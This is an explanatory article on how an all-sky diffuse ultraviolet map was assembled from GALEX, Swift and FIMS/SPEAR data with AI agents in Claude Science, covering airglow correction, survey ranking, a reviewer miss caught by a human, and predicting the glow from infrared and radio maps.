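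They also discarded fields with a reddening above 0.05 magnitudes and clipped out unusually bright pixels, including wisps of dust. About 5,500 square degrees remained, or 13 percent of the sky. Ménard's new map is meant to show the light that his earlier work discarded. If every field had a median of zero, structures much wider than a degree would vanish, including the brightening towards the Galactic plane, so the new map needed a different way of setting the offsets.

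A spacecraft far beyond the Earth's airglow could provide an outside reference. *Excess Ultraviolet Emission at High Galactic Latitudes* (2025) uses one, New Horizons, and describes a related survey in visible light, free of zodiacal light, with 16 fields far from the Galactic plane and eight more for calibrating the light that the Galaxy's dust scatters. After a correction for the difference in wavelengths, one good ultraviolet measurement of a field that GALEX also observed would fix c for every image linked to that field. Measuring several such fields would show whether c is the same across the map.

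赛博禅心's retelling does not report whether the agents used the overlap method, started from Murthy's corrected data or set the zero level in some other way. It does mention that Claude corrected all 38,000 observations again after leftover airglow showed up as faint circles. The circles were visible because neighbouring images had different offsets. An error common to all the images would not have produced circles, so their disappearance is evidence that the correction reduced the differences between images, but not that the zero level is right.

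### Which survey takes precedence

Where several measurements cover the same pixel, a mapmaker can average them or choose one. Murthy averaged the GALEX visits, weighting each in proportion to its exposure time. If the errors are independent and their sizes are known, weighting each measurement by the inverse of its squared error gives the least noisy average. Foreground errors complicate the choice of weights because a longer exposure does not reduce them.

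Ménard's map instead ranks its sources, with GALEX first and the model last, so a prediction never replaces a measurement. The ranking also keeps the source of each value clear, which is necessary for labeling pixels as measured or predicted. 赛博禅心 does not say whether Swift or FIMS/SPEAR ranks higher. Their order should matter little, because Swift can fill gaps only in the near-ultraviolet and FIMS/SPEAR almost only in the far-ultraviolet.

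A ranking can leave false steps in brightness where the map switches from one source to another. If the scales of GALEX and FIMS/SPEAR differed by 5 percent, a cloud of 2,440 photon units that crossed the boundary would show a step of about 120 units. Mapmakers often hide such steps by shifting gradually from one survey to the other over a narrow strip. This makes the map look better, but it spreads the mismatch over more pixels rather than removing it.

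A fixed ranking also doesn't reflect the quality of individual measurements. GALEX's counting noise is rarely a problem, because averaging over 10 arcminutes reduces it to about 4 photon units in a typical far-ultraviolet exposure, well below the foreground errors. But a GALEX exposure taken at a small angle to the Sun can have a large airglow error and still take precedence over FIMS/SPEAR. FIMS/SPEAR recorded spectra, in which the narrow lines of oxygen airglow stand out from the smooth glow of scattered starlight. It may therefore measure the absolute far-ultraviolet level better in the darkest parts of the sky, even though the map uses GALEX's values there.

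## What the agents did, and the error their reviews missed

The agents that gathered and aligned the surveys ran in Claude Science, an app for researchers that Anthropic released as a public beta on 30 June 2026. Ménard gave them short instructions, and they ran for hours at a time while he worked on other projects. They produced more than ten versions of the map in several days. Other agents approved one version after two rounds of review, missing a fault that Ménard later found by eye.

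### How Claude Science divides and records the work

A Claude Science user talks to one coordinating agent, which plans the work and can start other agents to do parts of it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026). The agents write code and run it on the user's computer or on a larger machine the laboratory already uses. Data stay in memory between steps, so even a very large data set has to load only once. The app asks before using new computing resources, and the user can split a session in two to compare approaches.

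Claude Science launched with the Claude models already on sale, including Opus 4.8, rather than a new one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Science, an AI workbench for the lab* (2026). Anthropic added more than 60 ready-made skills and database connections for fields such as genomics, protein structure and chemistry. On its product page, *Claude Science (beta)*, Anthropic promises a ready-made set-up for the major life sciences and does not mention astronomy. The agents on Ménard's project therefore probably had no special tools for GALEX data and had to rely on web searches and their own code.

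A separate reviewer agent checks the other agents' work. According to Anthropic, it flags incorrect citations, numbers that it cannot trace to a source, and figures that do not match the code behind them. It also checks calculations and can correct errors as the work proceeds. These checks address a familiar weakness of AI models, which sometimes invent references and numbers.

The app also stores a record with each figure, containing the exact code, the software environment it ran in, a plain-language description and the full conversation that led to the figure. Another researcher can use the record to rerun a step or trace where a value came from. This is especially useful for a map that combines data from several telescopes with a model, because the record contains the formulas and settings that a popular account leaves out.

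### What early users found

Anthropic announced the app with examples from its first users. Stephen Francis, who studies the genetics of brain tumours at the University of California, San Francisco, reported that his analyses took about a tenth of the time they used to. His group validated the results independently. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, used the app to write long reviews of the scientific literature. Each review used to take his team up to two years. He now has about ten, many over 100 pages long. In his set-up, one agent writes and another checks that the text is accurate and cites its sources faithfully. His team is still working with experts in each field to improve the checking agents.

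An unnamed user quoted by Anthropic says that Claude Science immediately found contamination by a laboratory virus in gene-activity data that the user's team had struggled with for most of a year. But Anthropic chose these examples to promote its product, so they show what the app can do at its best, not how often it succeeds.

A researcher at the University of Virginia tried the app on launch day and described the results in *Test Driving Claude Science* (2026). One task was to find out whether some groups of animals and plants move between the categories of the Red List of threatened species more often than others, an analysis the researcher had put off for more than a year. After a few lines of guidance, the app presented a plan for approval, then worked for about two hours without help. It spent most of that time waiting for data, because the code paused between requests to avoid overloading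 the Red List's server. Together with a literature review, the analysis used up the researcher's five-hour usage allowance and cost about $50 more.

The result included a comparison of the earliest and latest assessments of 36,492 species and other groups. It came with a warning that the apparent improvement among amphibians and mammals was almost certainly not a real recovery, since assessors often recategorize a species because they have learned more about it. The researcher considered the app a large step forward from earlier ways of doing such a project. But the researcher skimmed the code and found choices they probably would not have made, and planned to verify everything before writing a paper.

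In this trial, as in Ménard's project, an expert had postponed a tedious job, the agents did it mostly unattended, and the expert found problems on inspection. In the Red List analysis, the software also described a weakness in its data without removing it. Its warning about amphibians helps readers interpret the numbers, which still mix real changes with reclassifications.

### More than ten versions in several days

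A Chinese news article, 网易's *太震撼了，Claude画出首张紫外全天图！1.19亿颗星逐颗叠上* (2026), gives the fullest description of how Ménard worked with Claude. The two exchanged a few messages to settle the next step. Claude then computed for several hours while Ménard returned to his other projects until he had a new result to inspect. If each version took four hours of computing, a dozen would have taken 48 hours, which fits into several days if some runs continued overnight.

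After the search for data, a group of agents divided up the sky and evened out the differences within each region. For the calibration between telescopes, Ménard gave only a general direction and left the method to Claude.

Some of Ménard's instructions were more specific. 赛博禅心 reports that he told Claude to fill the gaps by inpainting, which means predicting the missing parts of an image from the available parts and data. According to 网易, he also told Claude to test the predictions by hiding regions with known values. Ménard writes in his acknowledgements that his contribution was limited to guiding the agents. If these accounts are right, that guidance included the general method for a third of the map and the main test of that method.

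Ménard estimates that the same work would have taken people weeks. 网易 attributes this to the pixel-by-pixel calibration and the need to repeat the analysis several times. Ménard has published research based on GALEX images, so he is well placed to judge. But he made the estimate without having a person or team do the same job without Claude Science, and he works for the company that sells the app. An astronomer starting such a project in 2026 would probably use some AI tool to write code anyway, so Claude Science would save them less time than it would save someone working without AI.

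If the estimate is right, the agents cut the project's total time from weeks to days. Ménard's own working time may have fallen much further, since he spent most of those days on other research. The agents depended on images that mission teams had spent years calibrating and making public, and neither figure includes that work. Ménard thanks those teams in his post.

### The circles in the darkest part of the map

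While looking through the processed images, Ménard noticed faint circles in the darkest part of the sky, each slightly brighter or darker than its surroundings. The circles were the footprints of individual GALEX images. Nothing in the sky produces such a pattern, so it had to come from the observations or the processing.

The cause was airglow that the agents had not fully removed. Both Chinese accounts describe this glow as uneven, which could mean that it varied from one image to the next or across a single image. Circles that are uniformly brighter or darker suggest that it varied between images, because a gradient within an image would brighten one side of a circle and darken the other.

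The circles showed up in the darkest region because leftover airglow makes up the largest share of the brightness there. For example, the scatter of about 20 photon units left between Murthy's far-ultraviolet visits is 4.5 percent of the 440-unit brightness of the dark field in Virgo. Near the Galactic plane, the ultraviolet background is brighter, and the much stronger edges of dust clouds hide the outline of a faint circle.

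Other agents had already reviewed the map twice and passed it when Ménard told Claude that he could see discs left by individual observations and asked whether it could fix them. The agents traced the discs to leftover airglow, and Claude corrected all 38,000 observations again. The new correction took a few hours and removed the discs.

Claude was right to redo the whole survey. The images in brighter regions had presumably received the same faulty correction, even if nobody could see its effect there. The model that fills the gaps also uses those images as examples, so errors left in them could have affected its predictions.

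This kind of correction can also remove real light. Changing only the overall level of each image, as the overlap fit does, preserves the dust clouds inside it, but smoothing away every feature about a degree wide would remove real clouds of that size along with the circles. The before-and-after pictures that 赛博禅心 reproduces do not show whether this happened, because the circles would vanish either way. A comparison with Murthy's map, or with the one by Hamden and colleagues, would show whether degree-sized clouds survived.

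### The warning at the start of the project

网易 and 赛博禅心 both report that Claude had listed this problem as a known issue when the project began. Both articles retell Ménard's post, so they do not confirm each other. But the report is easy to believe, because papers on GALEX have described its airglow since at least 2008, and an agent that searched for information about the data would soon have come across the problem.

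How much the warning could have helped depends on its wording. A reviewer told that airglow varies between observations could have confirmed that the code subtracted it and moved on, even though the code didn't subtract it well enough. An instruction to look for circles 1.2 degrees wide in the darkest regions would have been much harder to satisfy by reading code.

Human teams also keep lists of known faults. The team behind SPHEREx, a NASA telescope that surveys the sky in infrared, publishes one for its images. About 1 percent of exposures show diffuse bands or broad glows, which the team attributes to objects or particles passing quickly through or near the field of view. Others contain stray light from the Moon or from a bright star more than 2 degrees outside the field, and some have excess light that the team has not explained. The team warns that the list is incomplete and encourages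 users to examine the images before using them for science. The list identifies individual images, so users can leave them out. A general warning about airglow doesn't let users do this, because every GALEX image contains some.

### Why two reviews passed the map

The best-supported explanation for the missed error is that the standard reviewer agent looks for other kinds of fault. It checks whether citations are correct, numbers have a source and figures match their code. The map with circles could have passed all these checks, because its values came from real GALEX images and the picture showed what the code had calculated. The error was in the airglow correction, which a reviewer can judge only by comparing the result with what the sky should look like.

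This explanation fits what Anthropic has published about the reviewer, but it assumes that the two reviews used that agent or a similar one. The Chinese accounts describe them only as reviews by other agents. Ménard or Claude may have given those agents broader instructions, such as to look for anything suspicious in the map, which would make the failure more worrying.

The reviewers may also have looked at a picture in which the circles were hard to see, or at no picture at all. This is a guess, but the circles could easily disappear in a picture of the whole sky. If the picture is 2,400 pixels wide, a GALEX field near the centre is only 8 pixels across. If it has 256 shades of grey spread evenly from 0 to 10,000 photon units, each shade covers 39 units, and a circle that is 20 units too bright may not change shade at all. On a logarithmic scale from 100 to 10,000 units, the same circle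 would differ from a background of 440 units by two or three shades. In a close-up scaled evenly from 300 to 600 units, it would differ by about 17 shades.

Counting noise would have hidden the circles from any check of individual pixels. In a 100-second far-ultraviolet exposure of sky at 440 units, the noise in one of Murthy's 2-arcminute blocks is about 38 units. The difference between two neighbouring blocks has a noise of about 53 units, so a step of 20 units between them can't be distinguished from noise.

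The edge of a whole circle contains far more information. It is about 226 arcminutes long, enough for 113 blocks on each side. Averaging the difference between inside and outside over all of them reduces the noise to

*53 / √113 ≈ 5 photon units*

A step of 20 units is four times that. A person can similarly recognise a faint outline in a picture by taking in the whole edge at once.

A reviewer agent could run this test without looking at a picture. It would calculate the step at the edge of every GALEX field and measure how widely the steps vary, since bright and dark circles would cancel out in an average. Noise alone would make the steps vary by about 5 units, and offsets of 20 units would raise that to about 21. Real clouds also produce steps, so the agent would have to repeat the calculation with circles of the same size at random positions. A larger variation at the true positions would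 reveal the footprints. The code is short, and agents that could reprocess 38,000 images could write it. The project seems to have lacked a step that turned the known issue into a test.

The reviewers may instead never have received the list of known issues, or they may have assumed that another agent had dealt with the items on it. They may also have seen the circles and considered them too faint to matter. Claude Science's record could settle much of this, since it would show what the reviewers received, which files they opened and what they wrote.

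### How well AI models and people spot false features

An AI model can recognise faults in astronomical images when it has been shown what to look for. Space Daily's *Researchers from Oxford, Google Cloud and Radboud University gave Gemini just 15* (2026) reports a test of Google's Gemini model on images from three visible-light surveys, Pan-STARRS, MeerLICHT and ATLAS. These surveys look for transients, objects that appear or change brightness suddenly, such as exploding stars. Many candidates are artefacts, false features produced by the camera or the processing. For each candidate, Gemini received a new image, an older image of the same place and the difference between them. Given only 15 annotated examples per survey, it separated real transients from artefacts with an average accuracy of 93 percent.

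At that accuracy, a model judging 38,000 images one at a time would get about 2,700 wrong. That would be too unreliable for correcting a survey, but it could still alert researchers to a problem, since someone who recognises a few circles can trace the rest to the same cause. Space Daily lists speed, cost and the reliability of the model's explanations as remaining obstacles to routine use.

Gemini's task was much easier than the one the reviewers of the ultraviolet map faced. It was given one small candidate at a time, with labelled examples and a single question to answer, while the reviewers had to check a map of the whole sky for faults that could be anywhere and take any form. Gemini's success therefore suggests that the reviewers might have found the circles if they had been given a few examples of GALEX footprints and told to look for them. It provides little evidence about whether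 a model would notice an unfamiliar pattern unprompted.

People also miss artefacts in work they make public. Astronomers recently reported a large shell around VY Canis Majoris, an extremely large and bright star, in images from SPHEREx. In *The shell around VY Canis Majoris in SPHEREx is likely an artifact*, Karambelkar, Sharma and De (2026) found similar shells at similar locations around other bright stars in the telescope's Band 1 images, and concluded that the shell probably comes from the detector. Like Ménard, they reasoned that a shape that recurs wherever the instrument does the same thing probably comes from the instrument. The ultraviolet artefact was easier to identify once someone had seen it, because a grid of equal circles is not a plausible astronomical object, whereas a shell around an old star is.

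### How much the human check mattered

The incident is arguably evidence that the human check was indispensable. The problem was on the list from the start, the map had passed two reviews, and the circles might well have stayed in the published version if Ménard had not looked through the images that evening. He was also unusually qualified to inspect them, because he had already dealt with differences in level between GALEX images in his work with Chiang and colleagues. In his short request to Claude, he identified the circles as the marks of individual observations, which was a large part of the diagnosis.

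After one remark from Ménard, the agents found the physical cause, changed the correction and applied it to the whole survey within hours. A person who finds a fault late in a project may have to repeat days of work, and is strongly tempted to leave a faint one alone. Because this fix took so little effort, Ménard could insist on a better map even for teaching, where few students would have noticed an error of a few percent in the darkest regions.

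Both descriptions are accurate, but they concern different abilities. The agents failed to detect the fault but repaired it quickly once it was found. Detection matters more for trust in the finished map, because a fault can't be repaired until someone notices it. This single case is also weaker evidence about detection than about repair, because the agents' reviews may have caught many other faults before Ménard saw them, and both he and the agents may have missed some.

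A researcher could measure this by making randomly chosen fields in a clean version of the map brighter or darker by 10, 20 or 50 photon units, then giving the map to agents and astronomers who don't know about the changes. The share of faults each group finds at each size would show how reliable its reviews are. The planted faults should include some without sharp edges, such as a 5 percent error in the brightness scale of a whole region. Ménard could recognise the circles because they looked unnatural, but a dust cloud that is 5 percent too bright would still look natural.

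## Predicting the diffuse glow where no telescope looked

In about a third of the sky, the agents had no usable ultraviolet measurements and had to predict the diffuse light from other data. Infrared and radio maps of dust and gas cover the whole sky, including the Galactic plane, and they match the ultraviolet glow well over most of the area that GALEX observed. The match is worse in thick dust and near hot stars, which are both more common in the unobserved third.

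### What infrared and radio maps reveal about ultraviolet light

A dust grain either scatters or absorbs the ultraviolet starlight that hits it. Scattered light makes up most of the diffuse ultraviolet light. Absorbed light warms the grain, usually to about 20 kelvins, and the grain re-emits the energy as infrared light. In 1983 the satellite IRAS mapped this infrared glow at 100 micrometres, about 650 times the wavelength of the far-ultraviolet band.

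For a thin layer of dust, the two kinds of light roughly follow

*ultraviolet glow ∝ dust × starlight × albedo*

*infrared glow ∝ dust × starlight × (1 − albedo)*

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and the albedo is the fraction of intercepted light that dust scatters. The best-fitting far-ultraviolet albedo of Hamden and colleagues is 0.62, so dust absorbs the other 38 percent. Doubling the dust doubles both glows and leaves their ratio unchanged. The ratio does depend on the colour of the starlight, because visible light also heats dust but adds nothing to the ultraviolet glow.

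Radio telescopes detect the dust indirectly, because hydrogen atoms emit radio waves at a wavelength of 21 centimetres, and gas and dust occur together in fairly steady proportions. *Map of the Interstellar Continuum FUV Field within 800 Parsecs* (Lomeli, Silsbee and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard conversion of about 2.2 × 10²¹ hydrogen atoms per square centimetre along a line of sight for every magnitude by which dust dims visible light.

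Data from early ultraviolet instruments contained hints of a link with hydrogen, and comparisons with IRAS made it clearer. Such comparisons can mislead, because almost everything in the Galaxy gets brighter towards the plane, so any two maps of it will look related. *Observation of the Far-ultraviolet Continuum Background with SPEAR/FIMS* concluded that this shared brightening does not fully explain the correlations. It also compared the diffuse light with direct starlight and found a correlation of only about 0.46 (1 would be a perfect match), much lower than those with hydrogen and infrared light. The position of the dust is therefore a better guide to the glow than the position of the bright stars, although a good prediction needs both.

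The best predictor of brightness in one ultraviolet band is brightness in the other. *Mapping the Diffuse Ultraviolet Sky with GALEX* reports a correlation of 0.97 between the two bands, with the far-ultraviolet brightness about 1.41 times the near-ultraviolet brightness minus 158 photon units. Where FIMS/SPEAR measured only the far-ultraviolet, or GALEX's late observations only the near-ultraviolet, a model could use the measured band to predict the missing one. The prediction would still be imperfect, because fluorescing hydrogen molecules and glowing hot gas can supply 20 percent or more of the signal, mainly in the far-ultraviolet.

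### Filling a gap from its edges or from other wavelengths

Ménard told Claude to use inpainting, a term that covers two different methods. One uses only the ultraviolet image and fills a gap by extending the surrounding pattern into it. This works well for the slivers a few arcminutes wide between neighbouring GALEX images, because most dust clouds are larger than that and show on both sides. It works badly for a gap ten degrees wide near the Galactic plane, because a cloud one degree across could lie in the middle without showing at the edges.

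The other method learns how ultraviolet brightness relates to brightness at other wavelengths in regions with data at all of them, then applies that relation inside the gap. The infrared map shows the one-degree cloud, so the model can put it in the right place. This works only if the relation also holds inside the gap.

A mapmaker can also combine the methods by estimating the ratio of ultraviolet to infrared brightness from the edges of a gap, then multiplying it by the infrared brightness of each pixel inside. The ratio changes slowly across the gap if the starlight does, and the infrared map supplies the detail. In an invented example, the ratio is 400 on one side and 200 on the other, so a simple estimate for the middle is 300. If two neighbouring pixels there have infrared brightnesses of 5 and 7, their predicted ultraviolet brightnesses are 1,500 and 2,100 photon units. Filling the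 gap from the ultraviolet edges alone would give both pixels nearly the same value.

According to IT之家, the project used a relation across wavelengths, with visible, infrared and radio data as inputs. 赛博禅心 instead describes inpainting as the work of a model trained on vast numbers of photographs that can restore the damaged parts of a new one. This is probably a loose explanation of the term for general readers. A model trained only on ordinary photographs could draw a convincing cloud in the wrong place. The two descriptions are compatible if the model learned from images of the sky at several wavelengths at once.

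Neither account lists the input maps or identifies the type of model, which could be anything from a fitted curve to a neural network. IT之家 reproduces a picture of the visible, infrared and radio sky credited to Gaia, NASA's infrared satellite WISE and the hydrogen survey HI4PI. These surveys would be sensible inputs, but the credit doesn't establish that the model used them. The choice of inputs matters because WISE observed at wavelengths up to 22 micrometres, where much of the dust's glow comes from very small, briefly heated grains. A relation measured at 100 micrometres does not apply unchanged at those wavelengths.

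The inputs also limit the detail in the predicted regions. The hydrogen map that Hamden and colleagues used had one sample per half degree in its finer part, and a prediction from such a map alone could not show real structures a few arcminutes wide. If predicted regions look as sharp as GALEX images, the detail must come from a sharper input or be an artifact of the model.

### The measured relation in thin dust

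The 2010 GALEX map gives a simple version of what such a model has to learn. Its straight-line fits are

*far-ultraviolet = 106 + 302x*

*near-ultraviolet = 193 + 220x*

in photon units, where x is the infrared brightness at 100 micrometres in megajanskys per steradian (MJy/sr), a standard unit for the brightness of the sky. At x = 2, a typical value well away from the Galactic plane, the fits give 710 units in the far-ultraviolet and 633 in the near-ultraviolet.

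Infrared brightness has a correlation of 0.82 with far-ultraviolet brightness and 0.72 with near-ultraviolet brightness. Squaring these gives the share of the variation that infrared brightness accounts for, which is about two-thirds in the far-ultraviolet and half in the near-ultraviolet. Some of the remaining variation is measurement error, and some is real, because the amount and colour of the starlight differ from place to place.

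Even the average slope is uncertain. The same paper also estimates it from how fast each kind of light brightens towards the Galactic plane, and gets 210 instead of 302 for the far-ultraviolet. Most earlier estimates were between 200 and 300, but the NUVIEWS rocket measured 50 to 100 over a quarter of the sky. An agent that took a slope from the literature could have been wrong by a factor of several. Learning the relation from the calibrated GALEX images was the better choice, though any error in their calibration carries over to the result.

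Studies disagree even more about the constant in these formulas, which is the ultraviolet light that remains where the infrared glow is zero. Hamden and colleagues found about 300 photon units in the far-ultraviolet, nearly three times the 2010 value. *The Far Ultraviolet Background* (2021) cites a 2018 result of 230 to 290 units, of which 120 to 180 had no identified source. According to the 2010 paper, errors in the zero levels of both the GALEX and IRAS data would change the constant.

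*The Mystery of the Cosmic Diffuse Ultraviolet Background Radiation* rejects dust as the source of most of this light, noting that infrared brightness changes with longitude along the Galaxy while the ultraviolet background does not. Hamden and colleagues also found a nearly constant median of 800 to 1,000 units at all longitudes, but still attribute most of the light to dust. Their view seems more likely, because the strong correlation within individual parts of the sky is hard to explain without dust.

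Predicting the glow doesn't require settling this dispute, because a model can use a correlation without knowing its cause, and an evenly spread glow from an unknown source becomes part of the constant. A constant of 300 units would be most of the light in the darkest regions, many of which GALEX measured, but 3 percent of the light where the total brightness is 10,000 units, a level FIMS/SPEAR recorded in the Galactic plane.

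### Why the relation flattens in thick dust

These fits include only places with an optical depth below 0.7. Optical depth (τ) measures how opaque a layer of dust is, with a fraction e^(−τ) of the light passing straight through. At an optical depth of 0.7, half of the ultraviolet light gets through. With the dimming values that Bianchi and colleagues give for typical dust, this corresponds to a reddening of about 0.09 magnitudes, and the same layer would let through more than three-quarters of the visible light. The fits can therefore exclude clouds that look almost transparent to the eye.

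Hamden and colleagues found that the far-ultraviolet relation stays linear up to about 8 MJy/sr, and the relation with hydrogen up to about 10²¹ atoms per square centimetre. By the conversion Lomeli and colleagues use, this much hydrogen comes with enough dust to dim visible light by 0.45 magnitudes. The far-ultraviolet optical depth is then about 1.1, roughly where one would expect the relation to bend.

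Beyond that point, extra dust adds little ultraviolet light because starlight cannot reach deep into the cloud and light scattered there cannot get out. Infrared light at 100 micrometres passes through almost freely, so its brightness keeps rising with the amount of dust. *The Far Ultraviolet Background* likewise attributes the levelling-off in ultraviolet brightness to absorption outweighing reflection.

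A toy formula shows how large the effect can be. Imagine an evenly lit cloud in which every layer scatters the same amount of light towards the Earth. Light from a layer at optical depth t reaches the surface weakened by e^(−t). Adding up all the layers gives a total proportional to 1 − e^(−τ). If the optical depth reaches 1 at an infrared brightness of 8, and the curve starts with a slope of about 300, the result is

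*I = 2400 × (1 − e^(−x/8))*

where I is the far-ultraviolet brightness in photon units. The formula leaves out the constant glow and light that scatters more than once, and nobody fitted it to the sky.

| Infrared brightness x (MJy/sr) | Toy curve (photon units) | Straight line, 300x (photon units) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 531 | 600 |
| 8 | 1,517 | 2,400 |
| 20 | 2,203 | 6,000 |
| 50 | 2,395 | 15,000 |

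The straight line is only 13 percent too high at x = 2, which would be hard to notice in real data, but it is more than six times too high at x = 50. The infrared map also becomes less informative as the curve levels off. Between x = 20 and x = 50, the infrared brightness increases by a factor of 2.5 and the ultraviolet brightness by only 9 percent. Other influences on the ultraviolet light, such as a nearby star, then matter far more than the amount of dust.

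When the training examples stop at x = 8, the prediction at x = 50 depends mostly on the type of model. A decision tree, which averages the most similar training examples, would give about 1,500 units because it cannot predict a value above its brightest example. A power law drawn through the toy curve at x = 1 and x = 8 would give about 6,700. A straight line with a slope of 300 gives 15,000, while the toy curve itself gives 2,395. All of these models could fit well where the dust is thin.

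Ménard's model probably did better than this, because GALEX observed some thick dust. Hamden and colleagues' map includes the edges of the dense clouds in Ophiuchus, Taurus and Orion, where the relation has already flattened. FIMS/SPEAR also observed parts of the plane. Any reasonably flexible model could have learned from such data that the relation flattens, but it would have had fewer examples of how high the glow can rise near the plane.

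### What this means for the Galactic plane

The average infrared brightness gives an estimate of how much of the sky lies beyond the bend. The 2010 paper cites a cosecant law for the infrared glow too, with a slope of 2.6 MJy/sr. Under this law, the average brightness reaches 8 MJy/sr at 19 degrees from the plane, and the strip within 19 degrees of the plane covers a third of the sky. Much of the predicted third of the map lies in this strip. Individual clouds differ widely from the average, so some predicted pixels outside the strip have thick dust and some inside it have thin dust.

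At one degree from the plane, the law gives an infrared brightness of about 150, and the straight-line fit then predicts 45,000 photon units. The toy curve never rises above 2,400. According to Hamden and colleagues, FIMS/SPEAR measured values up to 10,000 in the plane, so the straight line is several times too high and the toy curve is too low in the brightest places. The toy curve's ceiling depends on how much starlight falls on the dust, and the plane has far more hot stars than the regions used to set the slope of 300. A model therefore has to learn that the relation flattens at different levels in different places.

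Distance also makes the prediction harder. Infrared and radio light cross the whole disc of the Galaxy, so those maps add up dust and gas over tens of thousands of light-years, while the ultraviolet glow comes from within about a thousand. A nearby cloud and a giant cloud on the far side of the Galaxy can be equally bright in the infrared, but only the nearby one has much effect on the ultraviolet sky. This hardly matters away from the Galaxy's plane, where most of the dust is close.

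Radio data could help separate nearby gas from distant gas, because hydrogen's motion shifts the wavelength of its emission and gas at different distances often moves at different speeds. Hamden and colleagues used hydrogen maps that combine all speeds, which is adequate for studying the sky away from the plane. In the plane, a model using separate maps for several speed ranges could give more weight to nearby gas. The method fails towards the centre of the Galaxy and directly away from it, where gas at all distances moves mainly across the line of sight.

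The dust and gas maps are less reliable in the plane. Hamden and colleagues put the precision of their infrared-based dust map at 10 percent, except in the densest clouds and closest to the plane. In dense clouds, hydrogen atoms also join into molecules, which do not emit at 21 centimetres, so the radio map shows too little gas where the dust is thickest.

The relation between ultraviolet light and dust can fail within single clouds. In FIMS/SPEAR observations of part of Aquila, ultraviolet light correlated with dust where the dust was thin, but not where it was thicker. In the Draco cloud, far from the Galactic plane, the ratio of ultraviolet to infrared brightness varied by a factor of 10. An average relation would put the Draco cloud in the right place but make some parts of it much too bright or too faint.

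### How hot stars push the glow up or down

Near hot stars, dust can be far brighter in the ultraviolet than expected from its infrared glow. The 2010 map has ratios of about 1,000 photon units per MJy/sr in Orion and around the stars Spica and Achernar, more than three times the average slope. At an infrared brightness of 5 MJy/sr, the average relation predicts about 1,600 photon units, while a ratio of 1,000 gives 5,000 photon units. One likely reason is that hot stars emit a large share of their energy in the ultraviolet, so dust near them scatters more ultraviolet light for the same amount of heating.

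Hot stars can also make a prediction too high. A star behind a thick cloud heats the cloud's far side, and the infrared light passes through to Earth while the dust blocks the ultraviolet. The cloud is then bright in the infrared map but dark in the ultraviolet. A similar problem occurs when one cloud lies behind another. In Ophiuchus and in the Coalsack, a dark cloud in the southern sky, thin dust in front supplies most of the ultraviolet glow and massive clouds behind it supply most of the infrared, so the infrared brightness is a poor measure of the thin dust.

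A hot star's position on the sky is therefore not enough to predict the glow around it, as the missing halos around Sirius and Adhara also suggest. The prediction also depends on whether the star lies in front of the dust, inside it or behind it. Without that information, a model could still learn that dust near hot stars is usually brighter, but this is an average over all three arrangements and may be badly wrong for any one of them.

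Lomeli and colleagues found the same opposing effects in their calculation of ultraviolet starlight within 800 parsecs (about 2,600 light-years) of Earth. Close to the Galactic plane, the ultraviolet light gets weaker as the gas gets denser, up to about 10 hydrogen atoms per cubic centimetre, because dust absorbs it. Between 10 and 50 atoms per cubic centimetre, it gets stronger again because dense gas tends to lie near young hot stars. A model trained only on thin gas would predict that the light keeps getting weaker.

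At the longer far-ultraviolet wavelengths, FIMS/SPEAR observed 74 percent of the sky, but according to the calculation in their paper, this area supplies only 60 percent of the starlight reaching the Sun. The other 26 percent supplies 40 percent, so it is about 1.9 times as bright per unit area as the observed part. These figures cover only direct starlight and FIMS/SPEAR's gaps. GALEX avoided bright stars more strictly, so the contrast between its observed and unobserved areas is probably at least as large.

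### Calculating the scattered light instead

The alternative is radiative transfer, which means calculating how light travels through dust. The calculation starts with a list of stars, their distances and their ultraviolet brightnesses, and a three-dimensional map of the dust. For each small volume of dust, a program works out how much light arrives from every star after dust along the way has dimmed it. It then calculates how much of that light scatters towards the Earth and how much survives the rest of the journey. For light from one star that scatters once, this gives

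*glow = light arriving × dust × albedo × p(θ) × e^(−τ)*

where p(θ) is the share of the scattered light that turns through the angle θ needed to reach the Earth, and τ is the optical depth between the dust and the Earth. Adding up all stars and all dust along a line of sight gives the brightness of one pixel. In thick dust, light often scatters several times, so programs usually follow the random paths of many simulated photons.

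Such a calculation includes the flattening automatically, because the dust dims light on both parts of its path. It also accounts for whether a star is in front of a cloud or behind it. It doesn't need examples from the Galactic plane, so it is well suited to filling in the regions GALEX skipped because they were bright.

Lomeli and colleagues carried out the first half of this calculation. They added up the light of 862,262 stars hotter than 7,000 K, using a dust map made from the reddening of 54 million stars. Cooler stars supply only 0.17 percent of the far-ultraviolet energy reaching the Sun. At the Sun's position, the total came to 0.74 times a widely used standard value, in line with existing measurements. They calculated how much direct starlight reaches each point in space, but not how bright the sky looks from Earth.

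The calculation leaves out scattering because including it would take too much computing. A sphere with a radius of 800 parsecs contains about 17 million cells 5 parsecs wide, so calculating the direct light in every cell already involves about 15 trillion pairs of stars and cells. Scattering would make every cell a new source of light for all the others. Leaving it out is tolerable when calculating the total energy in space, because measurements from TD-1 put the diffuse light at about 10 percent of the direct starlight, but not when mapping the diffuse glow, which consists entirely of that diffuse light.

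Their dust map would also give a coarse picture of the sky. A cell 5 parsecs wide spans 1.4 degrees at 200 parsecs, which is wider than a whole GALEX image. The map has no data within 69 parsecs of the Earth, so the calculation treats that space as free of dust. The map ends at 1,250 parsecs, but this matters less because most of the diffuse light comes from closer to the Earth.

Errors in the distances to stars can also be a serious problem. Lomeli and colleagues set the distances of two bright stars in Orion by hand, at 361 parsecs. An error of 10 percent would move such a star by 36 parsecs, enough to put it behind a cloud that it is actually in front of. Even an error that leaves the star on the correct side matters, because a star 20 parsecs from a cloud lights it only a quarter as strongly as the same star would from 10 parsecs. The learned relation avoids this error because it doesn't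 use the distances.

The calculation also depends on how the dust scatters light. Astronomers describe the direction with g, the average cosine of the angle through which the light turns. A value of 0 means equal amounts go forwards and backwards, and 1 means all the light continues straight ahead. Hamden and colleagues found g = 0.78 with an albedo of 0.62. An earlier analysis of data from the ultraviolet telescope FAUST found g = 0.68 with an albedo of 0.45. Under the Henyey–Greenstein formula, the usual description of scattering by dust, thin dust almost directly in front of a star would look about three times as bright with the first pair of values as with the second.

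Calculations of this kind had mixed success with the GALEX data. Hamden and colleagues' simplified scattering model fits the average glow well at more than 20 degrees from the Galactic plane. The 2010 paper found that existing models reproduced the general brightening towards the plane but failed for too many individual targets. It attributed this to the complicated structure of the dust and called for models that include clumps and repeated scattering. Dust maps have improved greatly since then, but a prediction for a single cloud still depends on details smaller than a 5-parsec cell.

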